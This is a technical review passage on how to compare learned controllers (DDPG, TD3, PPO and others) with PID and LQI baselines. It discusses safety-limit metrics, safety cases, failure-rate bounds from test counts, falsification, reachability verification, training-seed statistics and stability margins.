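Agyei and colleagues applied Sarhadi's criteria to four deep RL algorithms. DDPG, TD3 and PPO learn a policy directly, while TD-MPC2 learns a model and plans with it. The classical baseline was LQI rather than PID. LQI is a linear-quadratic regulator that also feeds back the integral of the error, and it had a model of each plant. All five controllers were designed to minimise the same quadratic cost.

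The plants were a chemical reactor whose output first moves the wrong way, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle, and the altitude of a real 27-gram drone. The table shows the best controller on each, with the drone results from hardware:

| Plant | Lowest squared error | Shortest settling time | Lowest command variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | PPO | TD3 | DDPG |
| Two masses | LQI | LQI | TD3 |
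| Underwater vehicle | TD3 | TD3 | LQI |
| Drone | LQI | TD3 | TD-MPC2 |

In both tests, the controller with the lower squared error also varied its command more. On the two masses, LQI had 29% less squared error than TD3 but used more than three times the control effort, and its command varied about four times as much. The paper's text describes LQI as smoother there, but its own figures show the opposite. On the underwater vehicle, TD3 had the lower squared error, 1.7 against 15.2, but its command varied over six times as much.

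The reactor results show how far reward and engineering criteria can diverge. On a linear plant, LQI minimises the shared cost function by construction, so no RL algorithm can beat it on that measure, apart from differences introduced by discounting and finite episodes. Yet TD3 settled in 3.3 seconds, compared with 7.7 for LQI, and used 6% more control effort. Many engineers would prefer that trade-off, and they could probably bring LQI closer to it by changing the weights in its cost function.

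Agyei and colleagues conclude that the RL algorithms can match classical model-based controllers without needing a model, but that their performance is "not significantly better" than simple state feedback. They also warn that small gains in reward during training may bring no practical benefit. They are more enthusiastic about a harder test on the underwater vehicle, with actuator limits and unmodelled dynamics. In that test, integrator windup made LQI oscillate without bound, while all four RL controllers recovered. The RL controllers still overshot by 20% to 58%, so the test shows only that they coped better than a baseline without anti-windup.

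### Safety limits, the missing criterion

None of Sarhadi's eleven criteria records whether the plant crossed a safety limit. Peak command concerns the actuator's limits, not the plant's. Overshoot comes closest, but it is a percentage of the step and doesn't depend on where the safety limit is. Integral squared error (ISE) penalises deviations above and below the target equally. If an insulin pump's target is 110 mg/dL, an hour at 160 is harmless and an hour at 60 is hypoglycaemia, yet both add the same amount to the ISE.

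Four further measures fill the gap:

- the share of runs in which the plant crosses the limit at all
- the total time it spends beyond the limit
- the furthest it goes beyond the limit
- the smallest distance to the limit in runs that never cross it

A report should give separate figures for how long a controller exceeds a safety limit and how far it exceeds it, because a reactor vessel may survive an hour slightly above its rated temperature but not a minute far above it.

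Roullier and colleagues report the last of these measures for the loader's safety filter, a layer of software that changes the RL commands when it predicts a collision. They compared three filters in simulation:

| Filter | Smallest clearance from an obstacle (m) | Mean tracking error (m) | Completion time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the next command | 0.17 | 1.65 | never finished |
| Corrects a sequence of commands | 1.59 | 3.60 | 177 |
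| Also steers back to the planned path | 1.08 | 1.49 | 137 |

The second filter kept the widest clearance, but Roullier and colleagues chose the third for the real machine. Both avoided every obstacle. Once a controller meets the safety requirement with enough margin, extra clearance adds little, and engineers can choose between controllers based on tracking error and speed.

### Beating a baseline and meeting a requirement

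A comparison with PID gives a relative result, such as "half as many limit violations". A safety requirement sets an absolute standard, which engineers derive from the hazards, ideally before training starts. If the requirement allows violations on 0.1% of days, a network that violates limits on 2% of days fails, even if PID violates them on 4%. A network that tracks worse than PID might still meet the requirement.

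A safety case needs the absolute result. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building such cases for machine-learning components, and Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to RL. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several zones that could damage its cargo. They fixed three requirements before training:

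| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 random starts | Verifiers' test, 500 random starts | Verifiers' test, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

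The vehicle passed with random starts but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans. The example contains no baseline. If a PID controller had reached the goal from those difficult starts in only 40% of missions, the RL controller would have looked far better by comparison but still failed the two requirements.

A safety case can use a comparison with an existing controller if that controller has a long, accepted record. Showing that a new controller is no worse on any hazard, under the conditions behind that record, can justify some of the same trust in the new one. Lower average tracking error does not show this, because it does not measure performance on each hazard.

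A requirement also has to be precise enough to test. The European space-standards body ECSS (2008) asks that a requirement state the quantity, its permitted range, the probability of staying within that range, and what the probability refers to. Engineers easily forget the last. Suppose an insulin pump must keep glucose above 70 mg/dL "with 95% probability". This could mean that every wearer is above 70 for 95% of the time, which permits 72 minutes of low glucose per wearer per day. It could also mean that 95% of wearers never fall below 70, which places no limit on low glucose in the other 5%. A third reading is that a random wearer at a random moment has a 95% chance of being above 70. Researchers adopt this reading, often without noticing, when they pool the time steps from all their runs.

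### Averages, percentiles and worst cases

The second of Imrie and colleagues' requirements limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but they compare this limit with an average across missions. An average of 15.94 steps would pass, yet it could arise if 90% of missions had 6.6 steps in the zones and the other 10% had 100, five times the limit. They could have tested the requirement directly by measuring the share of missions above 20 steps.

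Percentiles are useful only if they are high enough to capture rare large errors. Suppose one controller has a peak error of 1 in 990 runs and 20 in the other ten, while a second has a peak error of 1.5 in all 1,000. The first has the lower mean (1.19 against 1.5) and the lower 95th and 99th percentiles. But if an error of 5 destroys the plant, the first controller destroys it in 1% of runs. The reported percentile therefore has to be high enough that the share of runs above it is smaller than the failure rate the requirement tolerates.

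The 95th percentiles for the loader cover moments within a production cycle, so they leave out the worst 5% of the time, which is 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. For safety, it is usually better to reduce each run to its worst moment first, such as the lowest glucose or the smallest clearance. Researchers can then report the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the worst value across runs, along with the share of runs that crossed the limit.

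Papers should report the number of runs alongside these figures. With 1,000 runs, ten lie beyond the 99th percentile, but with 100 runs only one does, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one or two unlucky runs. The worst case tends to get worse as the number of runs grows, which penalises the team that tested more thoroughly. Publishing the conditions that produced the worst case lets others rerun both controllers under those conditions.

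A mean and standard deviation cannot replace these measures. ECSS restricts "3σ" statements to normally distributed errors and warns that small differences in the tails can determine compliance at high confidence levels. In a normal distribution, 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. In an exponential distribution, which may fit peak errors better, 1.8% do.

Failed runs can distort all of these statistics. The loader filter that got stuck has a mean tracking error of 1.65 m, less than half that of the second filter, which completed the course. Roullier and colleagues note that the figure covers only the 27 seconds before the machine stalled at the first obstacle. A crash has the same effect, because a run that ends early stops accumulating error. Researchers should therefore count failures separately and compare errors only over runs that both controllers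 completed from the same starting conditions.

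## How much of the operating range the tests cover

A failure count means little until readers know which conditions produced it. A controller's operating range is the set of states, setpoints, disturbances and faults that it has to handle in service, and coverage is how much of that range the tests or proofs examine. (Software engineers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's code that tests execute, which is a separate matter.)

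### What a coverage statement contains

For an insulin pump, the operating range includes the wearer's glucose and active insulin at the start of a run (states), the target glucose (setpoint), meals and exercise (disturbances), and a blocked tube or drifting sensor (faults). A coverage statement lists the values that researchers tested for each and the combinations they tested, because a pump may handle a large meal and a drifting sensor separately but not together. It also includes how the researchers chose the values, because a failure rate from random sampling applies only to the distribution they sampled from.

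When the starting state has only two dimensions, researchers can map the full range of starting conditions. *Learning Feedforward and Recurrent Deterministic Spiking Neuron Network Feedback Controllers* (2017) plots the starting angles and angular velocities from which each controller brought the plant to its setpoint. The simplest network, with two neurons, learned the task but succeeded over a smaller region than the PID controller. Researchers would have missed this difference if they had run only a few tests starting near the setpoint.

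Each further dimension multiplies the size of the map. With ten values per dimension and one simulated run per second, the cost grows as follows:

| Dimensions | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 8 | 100 million | 3 years |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

A drone's motion alone has 12 dimensions, before anyone adds wind or a failing motor. Even two values per dimension would take 4,096 runs.

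Random sampling avoids this growth if the aim is to estimate an overall failure rate, because the precision depends on the number of runs, not the number of dimensions. It is much worse at finding rare combinations. If a controller fails only when three independent conditions are each in their worst tenth, it fails in one run in 1,000, and 100 random runs will miss the problem 90% of the time. Engineers can instead choose runs that include every pair of values at least once. For six dimensions with ten values each, this takes 100 to 200 runs instead of a million but leaves most three-way combinations untested.

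### Between the tested points

Near an operating point, most plants respond almost linearly, so twice the disturbance causes twice the response. A PID controller is linear too, as long as the actuator stays within its limits. An engineer who has measured the response to one small step can therefore predict the response to a smaller step, a step in the other direction, or two steps in succession. The engineer can also determine with one calculation whether the loop is stable for all small disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues note in their overview of methods that a classical controller tuned by Bayesian optimisation keeps the guarantees that its structure provides.

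A network can behave differently between two points where it passed its tests. Compare the proportional controller u = 5e with a network that computes

u = 5e + 40·[max(0, e − 0.4) − 2·max(0, e − 0.5) + max(0, e − 0.6)].

Three neurons of a very common type produce the bracketed term. The two controllers give identical commands at errors of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, but the network's local gain is 45 between errors of 0.4 and 0.5 and −35 between 0.5 and 0.6. The plant in the earlier tuning example becomes unstable at a proportional gain of about 16, so the loop would be unstable if a steady load held the error between 0.4 and 0.6.

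Training seldom produces such a neat spike, and engineers can linearise a smooth network around an operating point, as they do a plant. But the network's local gains may vary between operating points in ways nobody chose, so each point needs its own calculation. A PID controller has the same gains everywhere, or a short table of them, and only the plant changes from point to point.

The linear analysis of a PID controller holds only where the linear model is accurate, and it does not establish how large that range is. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues studied a PID controller that is provably stable for small errors but diverged from 0.524% of random starts. To find out how far the stability guarantee extends, they used a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the setpoint that shrinks at every step inside a certified region. The region contained 88.4% of the random starts. For the other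 11.6%, only simulation could show what the controller would do, as with an unanalysed network. Large transients, saturated actuators and switches between gain schedules take a PID loop outside its linear analysis, and many accidents begin with one of these.

### What a clean test record supports

If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So if researchers see no failures in n runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

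| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a controller failing in 0.524% of runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 59% |
| 300 | 1% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.003% |

A controller that diverges as often as that PID controller is therefore more likely than not to pass a 100-run test. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), a study of learned control for skid-steer loaders, evaluated each controller in 300 simulated episodes. That is plenty for comparing average rewards, but even 300 episodes without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

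In the reactor study, Lee and colleagues report that the model trained on 100,000 examples eliminated errors of more than 10% in final power "on the sampled distribution", which they tested with 2,000 runs. That result supports an upper bound of about 0.15% per run on the rate of such errors. At that rate, a reactor that changed power ten times a day could still have five a year. Supporting a rate of one failure in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure. The bound applies only to the sampled conditions, which varied the target power but included no sensor faults or off-nominal operation.

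Failures weaken the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. If the designers retrain or retune the controller to fix a failure, the count of runs starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

The runs also have to be independent. Successive time steps are not independent, because a run that is going badly at one step will probably be going badly at the next. Runs that share a plant are not fully independent either. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tested their controllers on 64 simulated plants per family, with 128 episodes on each plant, and no episode failed. Treating all 8,192 episodes as independent would give a bound of 0.04%. But if a controller fails only on certain plants, the bound depends on the number of plants, and after 64 plants without a failure, the controller could still fail on almost 5% of the others.

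Hardware tests are usually much smaller. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) reports that a robot reached the surface in 24 of 28 trials with an RL controller and in 8 of 14 with a baseline. If both were equally reliable, a difference this extreme would occur about 6% of the time. The RL controller is probably better, but its true success rate could be from roughly 68% to 94%.

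### Testing each regime separately

When random tests follow normal service, most runs cover normal conditions. If large power reductions make up 5% of a reactor's manoeuvres, 2,000 random runs include only about 100 of them. Even if none of those runs failed, they could show only that the failure rate in that regime is below 3%. Researchers can instead divide the operating range into regimes and set a number of runs for each. They can still calculate the overall failure rate by weighting each regime by how often it occurs. In the reactor study, results by regime showed that most of the six-gain baseline's failures occurred during large power decreases.

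*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) applied a grid of pushes to a simulated legged robot, with 100 episodes for each combination of direction and strength. The researchers removed parts of the learned controller's action one at a time. Every version survived all the undisturbed episodes, so a test without pushes would have shown no difference in survival. Removing the corrections to where the feet land reduced survival over the whole grid from 77% to 67%. The strongest sideways push the controller could tolerate fell by about 1 m/s, while the strongest downward push rose by 0.3 m/s.

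A neural controller may perform better than a PID controller in some operating regimes and worse in others. Average performance then depends on how many runs the researchers happened to assign to each regime.

### Searching for failures

Falsification replaces random sampling with a deliberate search for a failing run. The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula that gives every run a score, called its robustness. For "glucose stays above 70 mg/dL", the robustness is the lowest glucose in the run minus 70. A run that dips to 82 scores 12, and one that dips to 65 scores −5. The search then works as follows:

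1. Simulate some random inputs, such as meal sizes and times, and score each run.
2. Let an optimiser propose new inputs that are likely to score lower.
3. Simulate those and repeat until a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

A failing run is strong evidence because anyone can replay it. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the optimiser did not draw its inputs independently from normal service and the 3/n bound therefore does not apply. For the same reason, the share of failing runs in a search does not estimate the failure rate in normal service.

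Searches for failures can also favour one type of controller. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained RL controllers to replace the classical ones in nine simulated systems, including a steam condenser and a water tank under PID control. They found that existing falsification methods were less effective on the RL controllers. If a search breaks a PID controller but not a network, the network may be safer, or the search method may suit PID better. Using several search methods helps distinguish these explanations, as does running each controller on the inputs that broke the other.

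ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools and a set of benchmarks that includes two systems with neural controllers. One system levitates a magnet, and the other is a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Two of the tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, could each run up to 1,500 simulations. CRLFal, a new entrant that trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the inputs step by step, could run up to 100. The agent's reward at each step reflects how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to violating the requirement, so the agent gets guidance before the run ends.

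Plain falsification may return a failure that occurs only in far-fetched conditions, such as when the wearer eats three large meals in an hour at midnight. Adaptive stress testing rewards the search for choosing likely disturbances as well as for reaching a failure. It might find that the pump fails after an ordinary dinner if the wearer forgets to announce it and the sensor reads slightly high. Researchers developed the method for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method's results depend on the probabilities that engineers assign to each disturbance, which may be little more than guesses for rare faults.

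### Proofs that cover every state in a set

Reachability analysis covers infinitely many starting states at once. It starts with a set of states, such as every combination of altitude between 990 and 1,010 m and climb rate between −1 and 1 m/s, and calculates a set that contains every state the loop could reach one step later. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no state in the original set can lead to a failure within the period analysed.

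The exact sets are usually too hard to calculate for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller. Tools therefore calculate larger sets that are sure to contain the exact ones, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. A safety proof based on a larger set is still valid, but if that set touches the unsafe region, the loop may or may not be safe.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a plant's next state is x + u, the controller is u = −0.5x, and x starts between −1 and 1. The true state halves at every step. A crude analysis adds the range of x to the range of u, which is −0.5 to 0.5, and gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps it gives a range of about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The error comes from ignoring that u is negative whenever x is positive.

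*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a tool that preserves such relationships by expressing its bounds in terms of the starting state. Another remedy is to split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each separately, but the number of boxes again grows with every dimension. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which finds the states that lead to a given set, to try to reduce the work.

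The latest results for neural controllers come from another ARCH-COMP category. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. A selection of results:

| Plant | State variables | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 s |
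| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | Three tools found a violation |
| Double pendulum, two networks | 4 | Two tools proved one network safe; three found a violation by the other |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | One tool proved it, for a reduced set of starts |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool settled it for the full set of starts |

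The proofs hold for every case in the sets they cover, but the sets are small. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car brakes in only one way, and each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. The tool CORA could handle the cart only with the range of starting states cut to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. A third tool could handle the quadrotor only with the range cut to one hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

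The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which makes the safe region hard to describe. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the trouble with the cart partly to its controller issuing a new command every 0.02 seconds, because each repetition adds to the excess. Training also affects verification time. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

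The result can also depend on how the tool models the control loop. Three tools proved that a network controlling a single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth modeled the network as acting continuously and found a violation.

The tools proved and disproved almost the same cases as in 2025, although one tool became several times faster on some of them. They are useful for small networks on plants with known equations, but a language model with 360 million parameters, like the one in the reactor study, is far larger than any network in the competition. None of the benchmarks includes a PID controller for comparison. In principle, the same tools could analyse one if engineers added its integral to the plant's state variables. A paper could then report how large a set of starting states it had proved safe for each controller.

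### One trained network or a training method

All the tests above examine a finished controller, but retraining the same network from a different random starting point, called a training seed, can produce a very different one. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made.

To show that one frozen network beats one tuned PID controller, researchers need only one training run but many test runs, and the result applies only to that network. If they claim that a training method produces better controllers than PID tuning does, each training run counts as one observation, however many times they test the resulting network. The second claim matters in practice if engineers will retrain the network for each patient or plant.

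*ELEVATE* (2026), in which an AI agent builds controllers for a four-legged robot, reports 1,750 test trials from five independent runs of the whole process and correctly counts these as five replications. *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025) can be confusing because its "multi-seed" evaluation covers 100 seeds and 10,000 episodes, but those seeds vary the test conditions, and training used one fixed seed. The evaluation shows that the trained controller performs consistently, but not that a second training run would produce one as good.

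The number of seeds needed to compare two training methods follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7·(σ/δ)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with RL for language models, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. It concludes that a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Against a PID controller with fixed gains, only the network's side varies between seeds, so about half as many are enough: 8, 22 and 50.

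Testing each network more times does little to reduce the number of seeds needed. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compared networks with and without memory, detecting a difference of 5 points took 43 seeds with one evaluation of each network and 36 with three. Detecting a difference in the share of training runs that succeed at all takes even more seeds, 93 for a difference of 10 points and 369 for 5.

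Researchers usually run far fewer. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 as standard practice. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, the 95% confidence interval extended an average of 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. A 10% difference between a network and a PID controller would be too small to detect with intervals that wide.

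A few seeds are enough to detect a large effect. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes training an agent directly on a physical system to increase drag. All ten runs reached the target when the agent received flow measurements, and none of the ten runs without them did. A split this complete would occur by chance about once in 90,000 experiments.

Sample size limits estimates of training reliability, just as it limits estimates of test reliability. If all 50 training runs succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that the next one succeeds is 92.9% to 100%, according to *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026). Small samples are particularly misleading when outcomes vary between runs, as they did for the 50 agents that Gu and colleagues trained. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) gives an example from a standard task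 in which a run either scores about −130 or fails with −200. Three seeds happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten seeds of the same method averaged −144.9.

### Picking the best seed

Suppose researchers train 20 networks that all have a true success rate of 90%, and test each one in 100 runs. Chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 95%. A PID controller with a true rate of 93%, tested in one set of 100 runs, will typically score about 93%. Comparing it with the best network will therefore usually favor the network, even though the network's true success rate is lower.

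*RLDISCOVER* selected the best of many candidate training algorithms for each task, then evaluated the winners again. On seven of nine tasks, the winner scored lower than it had during selection.

Choosing the best network is reasonable, since an engineer will install only one, but the selection has to use different runs from the final test. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues chose their settings on a separate set of validation plants, recorded the choice, and generated the test plants only after fixing the protocol. The PID gains should be chosen the same way, from several candidate sets tested on the same validation runs.

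In some published comparisons, only the neural controller is picked as the best of several candidates. Song, Lyu and colleagues tried various algorithms, settings and rewards for each of their nine systems and kept the best RL controller, but they used the classical controller that came with each system. They still found that the RL controllers did not always outperform the classical ones, and this finding is more convincing because the selection favored RL.

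Selecting the best networks cannot explain every advantage over PID controllers. *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (2021) filtered a large set of trained networks and highlighted the best of those that matched or beat the better of two PID controllers. But the networks' average rise time was already a fourth to a fifth of the PID controllers', a difference too large to come from choosing networks with favorable random seeds.

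Small advantages are less convincing because they may appear in only some training runs. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps* (2025), the networks settled about as fast as a well-tuned proportional controller. Some runs produced networks that appeared to do better on the real system, but the author did not claim an advantage because the method could not produce one reliably. If the paper had reported only its best run, the neural controller would have appeared to beat the classical one.

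## Robustness to delay, noise and a changed plant

Repeated training seeds and test runs show how a controller performs on the simulated plant, but the plant in service will differ from it and keep changing. Valves wear, aircraft burn fuel, a patient's response to insulin varies between morning and evening, and a replacement sensor may report half a second later than the old one. A stability margin is the amount of one kind of change that a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. An engineer can calculate the margins for a PID loop on a linear plant in a few lines, but has to measure or prove them for a neural controller.

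### Four measures of margin

Imagine cutting the loop at the actuator and feeding in a sine wave. The wave passes through the plant, the sensor and the controller, and comes back late and with a different size. Because the controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, a wave that returns half a cycle late reinforces itself when the loop is closed. If it also returns at full size, the loop oscillates indefinitely, and in most loops any further gain makes the oscillation grow. Engineers use four measures of how far a loop is from this point:

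- The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. It matters when a plant becomes more responsive, as an aircraft does when it speeds up and the same rudder angle produces more force.
- The phase margin is how much later, in degrees of a cycle, a wave that returns at full size could arrive before it was half a cycle late. It covers slow components that the model left out, such as a motor or a filter.
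- The delay margin is the same reserve in seconds. It matters when a sensor, computer or radio link slows down.
- The peak sensitivity is the largest factor by which feedback amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, compared with having no controller. A low value also guarantees some tolerance of gain and phase changes that occur together. Engineers usually aim for a value between 1.2 and 2.

### The margins of the example plant

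For PI control of the plant e^(-s)/(10s+1), a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second is multiplied on each trip round the loop by

L(iω) = Kp·(1 + 1/(iωTi))·e^(-iω)/(10iω + 1).

With the Ziegler–Nichols step-response gains, Kp = 9 and Ti = 3.33, a wave at ω = 1.43 returns exactly half a cycle late at 0.64 of its original size. The gain can therefore rise by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A wave at ω = 0.94 returns at full size and is 25° short of half a cycle late. One cycle at that frequency lasts 6.7 seconds, so 0.46 seconds of extra delay would use up the 25°. The peak sensitivity is the largest value of 1/|1 + L| over all frequencies, which is 3.4. The same calculation for the other tunings gives:

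| Tuning rule | Error after a unit load step | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin (s) | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler–Nichols, step response | 0.37 | 1.6 | 25° | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| Ziegler–Nichols, steady oscillation | 0.44 | 1.9 | 30° | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| SIMC, τc = 1 s | 1.6 | 3.1 | 58° | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SIMC, τc = 3 s | 4.0 | 6.3 | 76° | 5.3 | 1.25 |

The tuning with the smallest error is the most fragile by every measure. A network with an error of 0.8 would have twice the error of the tuning in the first row, but if it tolerated an extra second of delay, it would be the safer controller on a plant with an unreliable sensor link. A network with an error of 0.3 would have a smaller error than the first row but might fail after 0.2 seconds of extra delay.

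Separate gain and delay margins can also overstate how robust a loop is when gain and delay change together. The Ziegler–Nichols loop in the first row stays stable if the plant's gain rises by 30% or its delay grows by 30%, but becomes unstable if both happen at once. The default SIMC loop stays stable under the combined change, with a remaining gain margin of 1.8.

### Measuring a network's margins by experiment

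The calculation above relies on the controller treating large and small signals alike, which a network does not do. An experiment works on any controller:

1. Hold the loop at one operating point and insert an adjustable gain or delay between the controller and the actuator.
2. Apply a small disturbance and check whether the output settles.
3. Increase the inserted gain or delay until the output no longer settles.
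4. Repeat with larger disturbances and at other operating points, because a nonlinear loop may survive a small push and not a large one.

Sarhadi recommends such tests for every controller and notes that experienced engineers already double the gain (6 dB) as an acceptance test. Some textbooks ask for a delay margin of at least one sampling period, which is a very weak requirement with modern computers. Sarhadi suggests a margin of about a tenth of the rise time instead.

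In the harder of Sarhadi's two tests on the underwater vehicle, the margins ranked the controllers differently from the squared error:

| Controller | Squared error | Gain margin (dB) | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD with anti-windup | 1,260 | 3.5 | 0.19 |
| MPC designed with the rudder limits | 1,290 | 4.0 | 1.95 |
| RL (DDPG) | 1,690 | 18.0 | 0.41 |

The network had the largest error but tolerated the most extra gain, and it tolerated twice as much delay as the PD controller. The two classical controllers do not meet the 6 dB rule for gain margin. Sarhadi's results list the gain margin without a unit, but the paper defines it in decibels. A linear calculation from the paper's vehicle model puts the PD controller's margin at about 4.7 dB, which is consistent with reading the results in decibels.

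Measured margins depend on what the tester counts as failure. An actuator at its limit cannot deliver more force, so a loop with far too much gain may settle into a steady oscillation instead of diverging. A test that counts only divergence as failure would pass that loop. Papers that report measured margins should therefore give the failure criterion and the size of the disturbance.

Engineers can also add delay on real hardware. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) describes attitude tests on a quadrotor. With five samples of added delay, a baseline controller and two controllers with delay prediction tracked about equally well. With ten samples, the baseline became unstable, while the other two had errors of about 0.07 radians. At 25 samples, the error of one of them was only 11% higher. The results at five samples gave little indication that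 the baseline would fail at ten. None of these controllers was a neural network, but the same test would work on one.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, tested a PID controller, a linear-quadratic regulator and a DDPG network at different delays on a simulated process with a time constant of 156 seconds. The network, trained without delay, worked up to a delay of about 20 seconds and did worse beyond that. The two classical controllers also deteriorated, and diverged at 300 seconds.

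Wafi then added a Smith predictor, a classical device that runs a model of the plant with and without the delay. It gives the controller the undelayed prediction, corrected by the difference between the measured output and the delayed prediction. With the predictor, tracking on an unstable version of the process varied little with delay, although the runs were too short to show that the loops were stable. Wafi gave the predictor to all three controllers. A fair comparison requires this, because if a network learns to handle a known delay and the PID baseline has no predictor, the difference in their performance is partly due to the missing predictor.

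### Linearising a network

An engineer can linearise a smooth network at an operating point by computing the slope of its output with respect to each input. These slopes then replace the PID gains in the calculation of all four measures. The process takes seconds per operating point, so engineers can use it to tabulate margins across an aircraft's speed range.

The result applies only where the controller's slopes match those assumed. The network with a gain spike, described in the discussion of coverage, has a slope of 5 at zero error. Linearising it there gives a comfortable gain margin of about 3.3 on the example plant but misses the instability at the spike.

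Wafi points out that one cannot calculate a linear margin for a neural network by simply substituting it for the linear controller. The paper reports the ν-gap, a distance between two plants on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap is smaller than a linear controller's margin on the first plant, that controller also stabilises the second. The gap between the process without delay and the same process with 50 seconds of delay is 0.63. An earlier version of the study reported a "benchmark robustness quantity" of 0.79, which Wafi declines to treat as the network's margin. Anyone who did so would have concluded that the network would remain stable with 50 seconds of delay, more than twice the delay at which its tracking began to suffer.

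### Proving stability

A proof can cover a whole region of states, and unlike the reachability analysis described earlier, it usually holds for all future time. The most common tool is the Lyapunov function, the shrinking measure of distance that Félix-Arredondo and colleagues used to certify a region for their PID controller. Vernade and colleagues write that constructing one takes skill and experience, and that no general method exists for arbitrary systems. For a linear loop, the search reduces to checking a matrix inequality, so most proofs for networks try to put the problem in that form.

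One way to prove stability under delay is to replace the network with a bound on its slope. Wafi uses such a bound to derive a condition that guarantees stability for every constant delay. The condition applies only to plants that are stable without control, and it is very conservative. For the example plant, it requires a maximum slope below 1, although proportional control is stable on that plant up to a gain of about 16. A proportional controller that met the condition would leave at least half of any steady load disturbance uncorrected.

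Integral quadratic constraints are less crude. They describe each hard-to-analyse component by an inequality between its input and output. For example, the output of a common type of neuron lies between zero and its input. A solver then looks for a Lyapunov function that proves stability for every component satisfying the inequalities, including the actual neurons. An inequality can also describe the unknown part of the plant, so the same proof can give a robustness margin.

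Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, built this into training. After each reinforcement learning update, their algorithm checks whether it can prove the required margin, and if not, it moves the weights to nearby values for which it can. The margin is a disk margin, which allows gain and phase to change together. They tested the method on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, and required tolerance of at least 3 dB of gain or 20° of phase. Average rewards over three training runs, out of a possible 4,000, were:

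| Controller | Proven margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained without the constraint | none | about 3,000 each |
| Network trained with the constraint | 3 dB, 20° | about 2,250 |
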